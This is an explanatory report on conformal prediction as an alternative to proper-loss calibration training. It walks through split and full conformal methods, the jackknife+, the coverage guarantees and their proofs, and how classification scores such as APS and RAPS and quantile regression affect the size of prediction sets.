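# Conformal prediction as an alternative to training a model to be calibrated

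## Two ways to make a model's stated uncertainty reliable

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that turn a trained model's outputs into sets of answers designed to contain the right answer at a rate the user chooses. It belongs to uncertainty quantification, the study of how far to trust a prediction. Many models already output a probability with their predictions. A question-answering model may return an answer with a probability of 90%, and a reader has to decide whether to act on the answer or look it up. The probability helps only if it reflects how often such answers are right. The output alone can't show this, because the same computation produces both the answer and the probability, and a bad model can produce 90% as easily as a good one. The evidence has to come from either how the developers trained the model or a record of its errors.

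A model's stated probabilities are usually judged by whether they are *calibrated*, meaning that they match how often the model is right. Of all the answers to which a calibrated model attaches 90%, 90% are right, and the same holds for every other probability it gives. For a yes/no outcome y (1 or 0) and a model that outputs the probability f(x) for an input x, *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) defines this condition as E[y | f(x) = v] = v for essentially every value v that the model outputs. Calibration is a property of groups of answers, so no single answer can confirm or refute it. It also differs from accuracy. A model that gets 60% of a quiz right and attaches 60% to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities do not help distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones.

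### Training with a proper loss

Developers can aim for calibrated probabilities through their choice of loss, a penalty computed from the stated probability and the actual outcome. Training adjusts the model until the average loss over the training examples is small. Neural-network classifiers usually use *log loss* (also called cross-entropy), which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the outcome that occurred. With natural logarithms, an answer given a probability of 90% has a loss of about 0.11 if it is right and 2.30 if it is wrong.

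Suppose that an event happens 70% of the time and the model states a probability v for it. The average log loss is then

−0.7 log v − 0.3 log(1 − v).

If the true probability is 0.7, the expected log loss is 0.76 at a stated probability of v = 0.9, 0.69 at v = 0.5 and 0.61 at v = 0.7. Its slope, −0.7/v + 0.3/(1 − v), is zero only at v = 0.7, so stating the true probability gives the lowest expected loss. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) has a short proof of the same result for any true probability strictly between 0 and 1.

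A loss is *proper* if stating the true probability always gives the lowest average penalty, and *strictly proper* if every other answer gives a higher one. Some reasonable-looking penalties are not proper, such as the absolute difference between the stated probability v and the outcome (1 or 0). If the true probability is 0.7, this penalty averages 0.7(1 − v) + 0.3v, or 0.7 − 0.4v, which is lowest at v = 1, so training on it would teach a model to state certainty when the chance is 70%.

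Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, give the general definition of a proper score as S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q), where P is the stated distribution over outcomes, Q is the true one, and S(P, Q) is the expected penalty for stating P when Q holds. They trace the idea to weather forecasting, where Brier looked in 1950 for a score that forecasters could not improve by stating probabilities they did not believe. He proposed the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is also strictly proper.

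The definition also applies to models that see an input before they state a probability. Waghmare and Ziegel give the theorem that, among all rules for assigning probabilities to inputs, the one with the lowest average strictly proper loss gives the true conditional probability at essentially every input. For a question-answering model, that is the probability that an answer is right, given everything in the question. A rule that gives these probabilities is calibrated and as informative as the inputs allow.

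Actual training searches a restricted family of models rather than all possible rules, and the member with the lowest loss may not be calibrated even when the family contains a calibrated one. Błasiok and colleagues show this for logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum of the inputs through an S-shaped curve. They give a counterexample to the claim, in the user guide of the widely used software library scikit-learn, that logistic regression gives well calibrated predictions by default because it optimises log loss directly. Their example has a single input x. Half the cases are negative, with x spread evenly between −3 and 1, and half are positive, with x spread evenly between −1 and 3. Where the two ranges overlap, the true probability of a positive is one half; below the overlap it is 0, and above it is 1. No S-shaped curve can follow those two jumps. The curve with the lowest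 log loss gives roughly 0.8 just below x = 1, where the true probability is 0.5. A constant prediction of 0.5 belongs to the same family and is perfectly calibrated, but its log loss is higher, so training moves away from it.

A richer family of models removes this obstacle but leaves others. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which lowers the loss in small steps and reaches, at best, an approximate local minimum. It also lowers the loss on the training examples, whereas calibration depends on the loss over new cases. Błasiok and colleagues use this gap between the two losses to explain why the image classifiers of around 2017, which developers trained to fit small datasets exactly, were poorly calibrated, while later networks trained on far more data were much better calibrated.

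Błasiok and colleagues' main theorem is more encouraging than the counterexample, because it shows that a model can be calibrated even when its loss is far from the global minimum. If a model's 90% answers are right only 70% of the time, changing each 90% to 70% would lower its loss. Conversely, if no simple adjustment of the outputs lowers the loss by much, the model is close to calibrated. Błasiok and colleagues suspect that well-trained deep networks meet this condition, since a few extra layers could make such an adjustment and training would already have achieved the reduction in loss. They present this argument about deep networks as a heuristic, and the language models they cite to support it date from 2023 or earlier.

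A user outside the laboratory cannot tell from the output whether the family was rich enough, the optimisation went far enough, or the training data sufficed. But the user can collect questions with known answers and count how often answers given with 90% confidence are right. Engineers often use such data to fit a simple correction to the probabilities. Platt scaling, which uses an S-shaped correction, is the classic example. As of 2023, Błasiok and colleagues knew of no rigorous bound on the calibration error that remains afterwards. However, the same held-out questions can support a different kind of guarantee.

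### Measuring errors on held-out data

Conformal prediction leaves the model as it is. The user sets aside labelled examples that played no part in training, called the *calibration set*, and measures how badly the model does on each. For a new input, the method returns a *prediction set*, which is a list of answers or, if the answer is a number, an interval. *Coverage* is the probability that the prediction set contains the true answer. The user chooses an acceptable miss rate in advance, called the *error level* α, and the target coverage is 1 − α.

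Conformal prediction uses a *quantile* of the model's past errors to set the size of new prediction sets. The 0.95 quantile of a list of numbers is the value that 95% of them do not exceed. If an interval extends by the 0.95 quantile of past error sizes on either side of the next prediction, it should contain the truth about 95% of the time. A small correction for the number of calibration examples makes this provable.

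Papadopoulos, Proedrou and colleagues (2002) tried this on Boston house prices in *Inductive Confidence Machines for Regression*. They randomly split the data 100 times into 382 houses for fitting a regression model, 99 for the calibration set and 25 for testing. For 95% coverage, the margin on either side of a predicted price was the 95th smallest of the 99 calibration errors. The results for one version of the regression model were as follows.

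| Target coverage | Intervals that contained the true price | Median width (thousands of dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93.6% | 9.6 |
| 95% | 97.4% | 12.6 |
| 99% | 99.3% | 16.1 |

Prices in the data ran from 5,000 to 50,000 dollars, so even the 95% intervals spanned more than a quarter of the range. The intervals achieved their stated coverage, but a buyer might still have found them too wide to be of much use.

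For classification, the set is a list of labels. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, start with an image classifier and about 500 labelled images not used in training. They call the classifier's own probabilities a "heuristic" notion of uncertainty because nothing guarantees their accuracy. They use the 500 images to set a threshold based on the probabilities the classifier gives to the correct labels. The set for a new image contains every label whose probability is above that threshold. In their example of three fox squirrel photographs, the harder photographs get larger sets. The same method works for a question-answering model that chooses among listed answers. At an error level of 10%, an easy question may get a set of one answer and a hard question a set of four. At least 90% of the sets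 should contain the correct answer, and the number of answers in a set indicates how unsure the model is.

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, write the guarantee as

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

where X is the new input, Y its true answer and C(X) the prediction set. The inequality holds for any model, however poor, and for any number of calibration examples. Statisticians call it *distribution-free*, because it also holds for every probability distribution of the data, provided one assumption is met. The assumption is *exchangeability*: the calibration examples and the new case could come in any order without a change in their joint probability, as when all of them are independent draws from the same source.

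Conformal prediction's coverage guarantee doesn't require any of the conditions that proper-loss training depends on. If optimisation fails or the network is too small, the coverage still holds, but the prediction sets can become larger. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that a poor enough model can produce sets of infinite size, which contain the true answer but are useless to the user.

The probability in the guarantee is also an average over inputs and possible calibration sets, so it describes the procedure and need not hold for a particular prediction set. In *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, Shafer and Vovk (2007) explain this in terms of betting. Before seeing any data, someone can safely offer odds of 19 to 1 that a 95% prediction set will contain the truth, but they may want to withdraw the offer once they see the set. For example, if there are only two possible labels, a set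 that contains both is certain to be right, and an empty set, which can also occur, is certain to be wrong.

"Calibration set" and "calibrated" refer to different things. A calibration set is a collection of labelled examples from which the method computes its threshold, the cut-off that decides which answers to keep. A probability is calibrated if it matches how often the answers given that probability are right. Conformal prediction does not make a model's probabilities calibrated. A model that attaches 90% to answers that are right 70% of the time still does so after the procedure. Older papers also apply "calibrated" to prediction sets. The title of Vovk's "On-line confidence machines are well-calibrated", the first paper in the series *Conformal prediction (old series of working papers)*, refers to the sets' error rate. In this report, "calibrated" by itself always describes probabilities.

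### Origins and spread

The method grew out of work at Royal Holloway, University of London. In his 1996 inaugural lecture, reprinted in *Machine learning* (2025), Gammerman regretted that the classifiers of the day assigned every case to a class without expressing any degree of confidence. Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik added a confidence measure to support-vector machines in *Learning by Transduction* (1998). These classifiers draw their boundary using a few of the training examples, called support vectors. They fitted the machine twice for each new case, once with each of the two possible labels. If only a small share of the examples were support vectors when the case had one label, they had high confidence in the other. In a test on handwritten 2s and 7s, choosing the label with the higher confidence led to 5 mistakes in 100, against 1 for the ordinary machine, so they kept the ordinary machine's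 predictions and attached the confidence measure to them. Refitting for every new case was slow, and in 2002 Papadopoulos and colleagues removed the need for it by splitting the data as in the housing experiment. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, Shafer coined the term "conformal predictor" in December 2003, while writing *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (2005), the first book on the subject, with Vovk and Gammerman. *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) recounts that Lei and colleagues reintroduced the method to statisticians in 2013. The split version suited neural networks, which take a lot of computation to retrain, and researchers have since applied it to language models. In a remark added to his lecture in 2025, Gammerman describes these models as powerful but often overconfident, and reports a hope that conformal predictors could give them the notion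 of ground truth they lack, though any ground truth would have to come from the people who label the calibration set.

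## Split conformal prediction step by step

The housing and photograph examples both used *split conformal prediction*, which some papers call *inductive* conformal prediction. It keeps the calibration set separate from the training data. The method needs a trained model, n held-out examples with known answers, an error level α and a *nonconformity score*. The score is a function s(x, y), computed with the model, that is high when the candidate answer y fits the input x badly. For numerical answers, a common choice is the distance between y and the model's prediction. For a model that assigns probabilities to listed answers, Angelopoulos and Bates start with one minus the probability of y, so an answer with a probability of 80% scores 0.2.

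### The procedure

1. Fix the model and the score.
2. For each of the n calibration examples, compute the score of the correct answer.
3. Sort these n scores from lowest to highest and take the k-th as the threshold, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up to a whole number.
4. For a new input, compute the score of every candidate answer and return all those that score no higher than the threshold.

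If the answer is a number and the score is its distance from the prediction, step 4 requires no search, because the prediction set is the prediction plus or minus the threshold.

Suppose a model answers multiple-choice questions with four options, the calibration set has 19 questions and the error level is 10%. Then k = 20 × 0.9 = 18. Suppose also that the correct answers to the 19 questions have these scores, in order:

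0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.11, 0.13, 0.17, 0.20, 0.24, 0.29, 0.33, 0.38, 0.45, 0.52, 0.60, 0.68, 0.77, 0.91

The 18th score is 0.77, so the prediction set for a new question contains every option with a probability of at least 23%. If the model gives the four options 54%, 31%, 10% and 5%, their scores are 0.46, 0.69, 0.90 and 0.95, and the set contains the first two. If it gives one option 96%, the set contains only that option. If it gives all four about 25%, the set contains all four. The set can't be empty here, because the most probable of four options always has at least 25%.

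*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) states the same rule in terms of p-values. A candidate's p-value is one plus the number of calibration scores at least as high as its own, divided by n + 1. A small p-value means that few calibration questions had a correct answer that fitted at least as badly as the candidate. The prediction set contains every candidate whose p-value is above α. In the example, the 31% option has a score of 0.69, and two calibration scores (0.77 and 0.91) are at least that high, so its p-value is 3/20, or 0.15. The four options have p-values of 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, so the prediction set contains the first two, which are above 0.1.

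### Why the formula has n + 1

The formula uses n + 1 because the new case has a score too. With 20 calibration examples, that score can fall in any of 21 positions: below all the calibration scores, between two neighbours or above them all. The formula gives k = 19, so the threshold is the 19th lowest score and the coverage is 19/21, or 90.5%. Using the 18th lowest score, which 90% of the calibration scores do not exceed, would give a coverage of only 18/21, or 86%. The correction matters less as the calibration set grows. With 1,000 examples, it moves the threshold from the 900th lowest score to the 901st.

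The formula for k, (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, also sets a minimum size for the calibration set. At an error level of 10%, eight examples give 8.1, which rounds up to 9, but there are only eight scores. Angelopoulos and colleagues set the threshold to infinity in this case, so the method returns every possible answer. Even the highest of the eight scores would be too low a threshold, because the new score would exceed it with probability 1/9, giving a miss rate of about 11%. With nine examples, k is exactly 9, so the threshold is the highest calibration score and the miss rate is 1/10.

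For coverage of 1 − α, the calibration set needs at least (1 − α)/α examples, which is 19 for 95% coverage and 99 for 99% coverage. Papadopoulos and colleagues' experiment used 99 calibration houses, just enough for 99% intervals, so the margin of those intervals was the largest of the 99 errors.

### Why the guarantee holds

Let S₁, …, Sₙ be the calibration scores and S the score of the new input's correct answer, which the user does not know. The proof concerns the rank of S among all n + 1 scores. Assume for now that no two of them are equal.

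By step 4, the prediction set contains the correct answer exactly when S is no higher than the threshold, which is the k-th lowest calibration score. This happens exactly when fewer than k calibration scores are below S, meaning that S is among the k lowest of all n + 1 scores.

Exchangeability enters at this point and nowhere else. If the calibration examples and the new case are exchangeable, so are their scores, because one fixed function computes them all. S is then equally likely to be the lowest of the n + 1 scores, the second lowest, and so on up to the highest. Each position has probability 1/(n + 1), so

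P(the set contains the correct answer) = k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

The inequality holds because k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. In the example with 19 questions, the probability is exactly 18/20, or 90%.

Ties can only raise the coverage. If equal scores are ordered at random, S is still equally likely to be in any of the n + 1 positions. Whenever it is among the first k, it is no higher than the threshold, so the set contains the correct answer. The set also contains the correct answer when S equals the threshold but the random ordering puts it after the first k.

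The proof doesn't depend on the model's accuracy, the size of the scores, or whether the probabilities behind them are calibrated, as long as the same function computes every score. The score could even be a random number, drawn afresh for each question and option. In the example, the correct answer would still be in the set 90% of the time, but so would each wrong answer, and the sets would contain an average of 3.6 of the four options. The size of the sets depends on both the network and the choice of score.

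### How far coverage can exceed the target

Rounding up adds less than one to (n + 1)(1 − α), so without ties the coverage lies between two limits:

1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the correct answer) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

With 1,000 calibration examples and a 90% target, the coverage is between 90% and 90.1%, so very large sets are not a sign that the procedure is too cautious. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that a poor model's intervals are wide because its errors are large, and are no wider than those errors require.

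The upper limit is guaranteed only if no scores are tied. Suppose a crude score is 0 for the model's top-ranked option and 1 for all others, and the top-ranked option is right 80% of the time. With 19 calibration questions, the threshold is 0 only if the model gets at least 18 of them right, which happens about 8% of the time. Otherwise the threshold is 1 and the set contains every option. Coverage is therefore about 98%, well above the 95% upper limit. Angelopoulos and Bates note that adding a tiny random amount to each score removes the ties and restores the limit.

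### Coverage with one particular calibration set

The coverage guarantee is an average over calibration sets, but a user normally collects only one, computes one threshold and applies it to thousands of new cases. If that calibration set happens to contain unusually easy questions, the threshold will be too low, and the prediction sets will miss the correct answer at a rate above α for as long as the user keeps that threshold.

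For independent draws from one source and scores with a continuous distribution, the size of this effect has an exact description. Let F(t) be the probability that a new case's correct answer has a score of at most t. The coverage with a given threshold q is then F(q). Applying F to the calibration scores turns them into n independent numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the coverage behaves like the k-th lowest of n such numbers. This quantity follows a *Beta distribution*, a standard distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, with parameters k and n + 1 − k. Its mean is k/(n + 1), in agreement with the theorem, and its standard deviation is

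√( k(n + 1 − k) / ((n + 1)²(n + 2)) ).

For n = 100, k is 91 and the standard deviation is √(910/1,040,502), or about 0.03. The table gives the results for a 90% target.

| Calibration examples | Threshold | Average coverage | Standard deviation | Chance that coverage is below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 18th lowest score | 90.0% | 0.065 | 20% |
| 100 | 91st | 90.1% | 0.030 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 901st | 90.0% | 0.0095 | below 0.01% |

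The average is the same in every row, apart from rounding, but with 19 calibration questions, one user in five would get sets that miss more than 15% of the time. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 examples for most purposes, since coverage is then typically between 88% and 92%. The standard deviation is roughly proportional to 1/√n, so halving it takes about four times as many examples.

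A user who wants protection against an unlucky calibration set can ask for more than a good average. Vovk proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the miss rate is no higher than

α + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

For 1,000 examples, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound guarantees coverage of at least 86.1% for at least 95% of calibration sets. Vovk calls the bound "somewhat crude", and the figure calculated from the Beta distribution is about 88.4%. To раise the guaranteed coverage to 90% for at least 95% of calibration sets, the user can run the procedure at the lower error level α − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), which is about 0.061. The threshold then moves from the 901st score to the 940th, and the prediction sets grow.

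*Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (Bian and Barber, 2022) traces this kind of two-part guarantee to work by Wilks in 1941 on "tolerance limits", ranges that contain a stated share of a population with a stated confidence. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes coverage for a given calibration set as an increasingly popular line of work. This work deals with chance variation in which calibration examples are drawn. Coverage can also differ between groups of inputs, and a larger calibration set does not by itself remove those differences.

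### Why the calibration examples must be new to the model

Split conformal prediction computes the scores on examples that were not used to train the model. Reusing the training examples would save data, but a model usually fits them better than new cases, so their scores would be too low. In an extreme case, a network gives a probability of 100% to the correct answer for every training question. All the scores are then 0, so the threshold is also 0. The prediction set for a new question contains only options with a probability of 100%, so it is often empty.

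The rank argument fails here because the model was fitted to the n examples but not to the new case. The new score therefore tends to be near the top of the list instead of being equally likely to take any position. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *Predictive inference with the jackknife+*, construct an artificial case in which intervals built from training errors never contain the true value. They expect such intervals to contain it less often than the target rate in ordinary use as well.

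The same restriction applies to the choice of score. Suppose a user tries 100 scores on the same 100 calibration questions and keeps the one that gives the smallest sets. To isolate the effect of selection, suppose also that every score is a random number between 0 and 1, so none is better than another. The coverage then equals the threshold. Each threshold is about 0.90 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.03, but the lowest of the 100, which gives the smallest sets, is typically a little over 0.80. The user would report 90% coverage and get little more than 80%. The user can avoid this by choosing the score on separate labelled data that isn't used to compute the threshold.

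According to Angelopoulos and colleagues, the user may do anything with the training data to build the model and the score, as long as the calibration examples and the new case remain exchangeable given the training data. This holds, for example, if the training data are independent of both. The training data may come from a different source. A company can take a network that someone else trained on unknown data and compute a valid threshold from its own labelled questions, provided those questions were not in the training data and resemble the ones the network will be used on.

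### Using all the data

Splitting the data leaves fewer examples for fitting the model. In the housing experiment, 99 of the 481 labelled houses went into the calibration set. Fitting on fewer examples tends to make the model's errors larger and its intervals wider, but a smaller calibration set makes the coverage more variable. Two other methods use every labelled example for both fitting and calibration, but they require training the model many times.

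*Full conformal prediction* is the older of the two. To test a candidate answer y for a new input x, it adds the pair (x, y) to the n labelled examples, trains the model on all n + 1 and uses it to score each of them. The candidate stays in the set if its score is no higher than the k-th lowest of the other n. The method retrains the model and recomputes the scores for every candidate. Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik's early experiments worked in much the same way.

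Here the model trains on the examples that it scores, including the new case. When the candidate is the correct answer, all n + 1 examples are genuine and the model has trained on every one of them. Their scores are then exchangeable, and the rank argument gives a coverage of at least 1 − α. The models trained on wrong candidates affect the size of the set but not the guarantee. The guarantee also requires the training method to treat the examples symmetrically, so that their order makes no difference. Bian and Barber note that training with random steps can also qualify if it draws the examples uniformly at random.

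Full conformal prediction often, but not always, gives narrower intervals than the split method, as *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) points out. For linear regression and a few other models, mathematical shortcuts avoid the repeated training. In most other cases, Barber and colleagues consider the method impractical because it takes too much computation, even on data sets of moderate size.

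"Predictive inference with the jackknife+" proposes the *jackknife+* as a compromise for numerical answers. The method trains the model n times, leaving out a different example each time. Let Rᵢ be the error on example i of the model trained without it, and let mᵢ be that model's prediction for the new input. The upper end of the interval is the k-th lowest of the n values mᵢ + Rᵢ, and the lower end is the k-th highest of the n values mᵢ − Rᵢ. The older, ordinary *jackknife* uses the same errors but centres its interval on the prediction of a model trained on all n examples. It has no general guarantee, because that model can be worse than the n models that produced the errors.

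The jackknife+ guarantees a coverage of only 1 − 2α, so a nominal 90% interval may have a true coverage as low as 80%. The factor of 2 comes from comparing cases in pairs. Take any two of the n + 1 cases (the labelled examples and the new case), train the model without either of them, and see which has the larger error. If the interval misses the true value, the new case has the larger error in at least (1 − α)(n + 1) of its n comparisons. Suppose that m of the n + 1 cases do this badly. Each of them can have the smaller or an equal error in at most α(n + 1) − 1 comparisons. But the m cases also have m(m − 1)/2 comparisons with one another, and in each of these at least one of the two does not have the larger error. Hence

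m(m − 1)/2 ≤ m(α(n + 1) − 1),

which makes m smaller than 2α(n + 1). By exchangeability, the new case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so the probability that it is one of these m is below 2α.

Barber and colleagues construct data and a training method for which the coverage comes close to 1 − 2α when n is large, which shows that no better guarantee is possible without further assumptions. In practice they usually observed coverage near 1 − α. The table compares the methods, using their counts of training runs. The third column applies the counts to 481 labelled houses, 25 new houses and a grid of 100 candidate prices.

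| Method | Training runs | Runs for the housing data | Guaranteed coverage | Usual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 1 | 1 | 1 − α | about 1 − α |
| Jackknife+ | one per labelled example | 481 | 1 − 2α | about 1 − α |
| Full conformal | one per new input and candidate answer | 2,500 | 1 − α | about 1 − α, higher if the model overfits |

A related method, *CV+*, reduces computation further by leaving out a whole group of examples at a time. With ten groups it needs ten training runs, and its guarantee is slightly weaker than that of the jackknife+.

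The gap between the guarantee and the usual result narrows if the training method is *stable*, meaning that removing one example rarely changes the prediction for a new input by much. If a model averages the answers of the K most similar of its n training examples, removing one example matters only if it is among those K, which happens with probability K/n. Barber and colleagues show that the jackknife+ with this model has coverage of at least 1 − α − 4√(K/n). With K = 10 and 100,000 examples, a 90% target gives at least 86%. With 1,000 examples the formula gives only 50%, so the general guarantee of 80% is more useful.

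Splitting also gives better protection against an unlucky data set. As the calibration set grows, the coverage of the split method clusters around the target, whatever the model. Bian and Barber prove that neither full conformal prediction nor the jackknife+ has this property without further assumptions. For inputs that vary continuously, they construct a training method that, for large n, leads to coverage close to zero for about a fraction α of all data sets. With a 90% target, full conformal prediction still meets its guarantee because coverage is close to 100% for the other 90% of data sets, but a user with one of the bad data sets would get intervals that almost always miss. These constructions are artificial, though Bian and Barber also found highly variable coverage in simulations with unstable models. *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free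 prediction methods* (2023) again identifies stability as the remedy.

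## How the network and its training affect the size of the sets

The coverage guarantee holds even if the network's scores are random, as in the earlier example with four options. But with ten classes and a 90% target, random scores give sets of nine labels on average. The average size of a set equals the coverage plus the average number of wrong labels, which here is 0.9 plus 8.1. A good network can bring the number of wrong labels close to zero. In *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, Dabah and Tirer (2024) used a network called ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network classified 94.6% of the photographs correctly, and its 90% sets had 0.91 labels on average, of which about 0.01 were wrong.

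### Three scores for classification

The last step of most neural classifiers is the *softmax* function. It takes one raw output for each label, called a logit, and turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

These are the network's stated probabilities. Let p₍₁₎ be the highest of them, p₍₂₎ the second highest and so on, and let r be the rank of the candidate label y. Three common nonconformity scores are

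- one minus the probability: 1 − p₍ᵣ₎
- adaptive prediction sets (APS): p₍₁₎ + p₍₂₎ + … + p₍ᵣ₎
- regularised adaptive prediction sets (RAPS): p₍₁₎ + p₍₂₎ + … + p₍ᵣ₎ + λ · max(0, r − m)

The user chooses λ, the strength of the RAPS penalty, and m, the rank at which it starts. The table shows the scores for one photograph, with λ = 0.1 and m = 1. The thresholds in the last row are invented, but in practice each score would also have its own threshold.

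| Label | Probability | One minus the probability | APS | RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Dog | 30% | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Cat | 12% | 0.88 | 0.92 | 1.12 |
| Wolf | 5% | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.27 |
| Deer | 3% | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| *Threshold* | | *0.75* | *0.92* | *1.00* |

The first score keeps every label with a probability of at least 25%, so its set contains the fox and the dog. APS also includes the cat, but RAPS does not.

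Scoring each label by one minus its probability would give the smallest possible sets on average if the network's probabilities were the true ones, as Dabah and Tirer note. But this score applies the same cut-off to easy and hard inputs. If a photograph is as hard as possible and the network gives ten labels 10% each, a 25% cut-off leaves the set empty. Accurate networks produce empty sets too. If a network's top label is right 95% of the time, bringing the coverage down to 90% means leaving out some correct top labels. A top label is left out only when it falls short of the cut-off, and then every other label does too, so the set is empty. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the sets averaged 0.91 labels, so at least 9% of them were empty. A user who dislikes empty sets can return the top label instead, which never lowers the coverage.

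Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, designed APS to give hard inputs larger sets. They started with a hypothetical classifier whose probabilities are all correct. For 90% coverage on a given input, it would add labels from the most probable downwards until their total reached 90%. A real network's probabilities are inaccurate, so stopping at 90% would not guarantee 90% coverage. APS therefore uses the running total as the score and the calibration set to choose the stopping point. If stopping at 93% includes the correct label for 90% of the calibration examples, the threshold is about 0.93. For the photograph with ten equally probable labels, the threshold of 0.92 in the table gives a set of nine.

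The usual version of APS counts only a random fraction of the candidate label's own probability, because whole labels rarely add up to exactly the required total. In an example from Romano and colleagues, the true probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%, and the target coverage is 50%. Always returning the top label would give 60% coverage, so the ideal procedure returns an empty set one time in six, which lowers coverage to 50%.

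### Why adaptive sets can be too large

APS works less well when there are many possible labels. *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2020) tested it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A network gives most of these classes tiny probabilities, and their order is largely random. For some calibration photographs, the correct label is far down the list, where the running total is close to 1. If there are enough of these photographs, the threshold is also close to 1, and the sets for other photographs include many improbable labels. The RAPS penalty adds to the running total for each further label, so the order of the improbable ones matters less.

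The table shows the average number of labels in 90% sets for three networks, from 100 random splits with 20,000 photographs for calibration and 20,000 for evaluation. The "fixed size" column is for an alternative that returns nearly the same number of top labels for every photograph.

| Network | Top label correct | Fixed size | APS | RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 2.63 | 10.4 | 2.11 |
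| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 5.72 | 16.2 | 4.43 |
| Inception | 69.5% | 6.30 | 89.1 | 5.32 |

ResNet-18 and Inception are almost equally accurate, but Inception's APS sets are more than five times as large. RAPS removes most of that difference. Accuracy still affects set size under RAPS, and the most accurate network in the table has sets less than half the size of the others.

A strong penalty makes larger sets less likely than smaller ones to contain the correct label. With λ = 1 and m = 5, no ResNet-152 set had more than five labels, but sets of four or five contained the correct label only 83% of the time, compared with 93% for sets of at most one. Without a penalty, larger sets had higher coverage than smaller ones, with 97% for sets of more than 100 labels. A light penalty of λ = 0.001 kept coverage between 88% and 93% for sets of every size.

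### Intervals whose width varies

For numerical answers, the distance score gives every input an interval of the same width, so a price estimate for a cheap flat in a uniform block gets the same margin as one for an unusual mansion. An older remedy divides each error by a second model's estimate of its size. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, point out that this second model learns from errors on the training data. A neural network may fit those data almost perfectly, and its training errors are then a poor guide to where it will go wrong on new cases.

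Romano, Patterson and Candès change what the network learns. Instead of one central prediction, it estimates a lower limit l(x) and an upper limit u(x), which for 90% coverage are the 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles of the answer given the input. The training uses the *pinball loss*, which for the τ quantile and an estimate q is

τ(y − q) if y is above q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) otherwise.

For τ = 0.95, an estimate that is too low adds 19 times as much to the loss as one that is too high by the same amount, so the average loss is lowest when 5% of answers lie above the estimate.

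The limits are still only estimates, so the calibration set has to correct them. The score is

s(x, y) = max(l(x) − y, y − u(x)),

which is positive if y lies outside the limits and negative if it lies inside. If the limits for a house are 20 and 26 thousand dollars, a true price of 29 has a score of 3 and a true price of 22 has a score of −2. The prediction set runs from l(x) − q to u(x) + q, where q is the usual conformal threshold. A threshold of 1.5 widens this interval to 18.5–27.5, and a threshold of −0.5 narrows it to 20.5–25.5. The method can therefore shorten intervals that were too cautious as well as lengthen those that were too narrow.

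Romano and colleagues compared the methods on 11 data sets, with 20 random splits of each and a 90% target. They divided the answers in each data set by their average absolute value to make the widths comparable.

| Neural-network method | Average width | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal, one width for all inputs | 2.16 | 89.9% |
| Conformal, errors divided by their estimated size | 1.81 | 90.0% |
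| Quantile estimates without a calibration set | 1.49 | 88.5% |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 1.40 | 90.1% |

Training the network to estimate quantiles made the conformal intervals 35% shorter than the standard ones. The uncorrected quantile network did fairly well on average, but Romano and colleagues cite other experiments in which such networks, with some settings, had coverage well below 50% against a 95% target. Because the two limits are estimated separately, the lower can also exceed the upper. Romano and colleagues rarely saw this, and *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Efficiency in Conformalized Regression* (2025) proves that it is unlikely for linear models with a large enough training set.

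### Whether better calibrated probabilities give smaller sets

APS imitates a classifier that knows the true probabilities, so we might expect better calibrated probabilities to give better sets. Several research groups, including Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, adjusted their networks' probabilities with *temperature scaling*, a version of Platt scaling with a single parameter, before applying conformal prediction. Temperature scaling divides every logit by a number T, the temperature, before the softmax. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities, which corrects overconfidence, and one below 1 sharpens them. The order of the labels doesn't change, so the accuracy stays the same.

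Dabah and Tirer tested how this step affects set size. For each network they used 10% of the validation photographs to find the temperature that gave the best-calibrated probabilities and another 10% to compute the conformal threshold. They repeated this 100 times with different random selections. The table gives average set sizes for 90% coverage, before and after temperature scaling. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

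| Data and network | Temperature | One minus the probability | APS | RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 1.76 | 0.91 → 0.91 | 1.04 → 1.13 | 0.98 → 1.05 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet50 | 1.52 | 1.62 → 1.57 | 5.31 → 9.14 | 2.88 → 4.96 |
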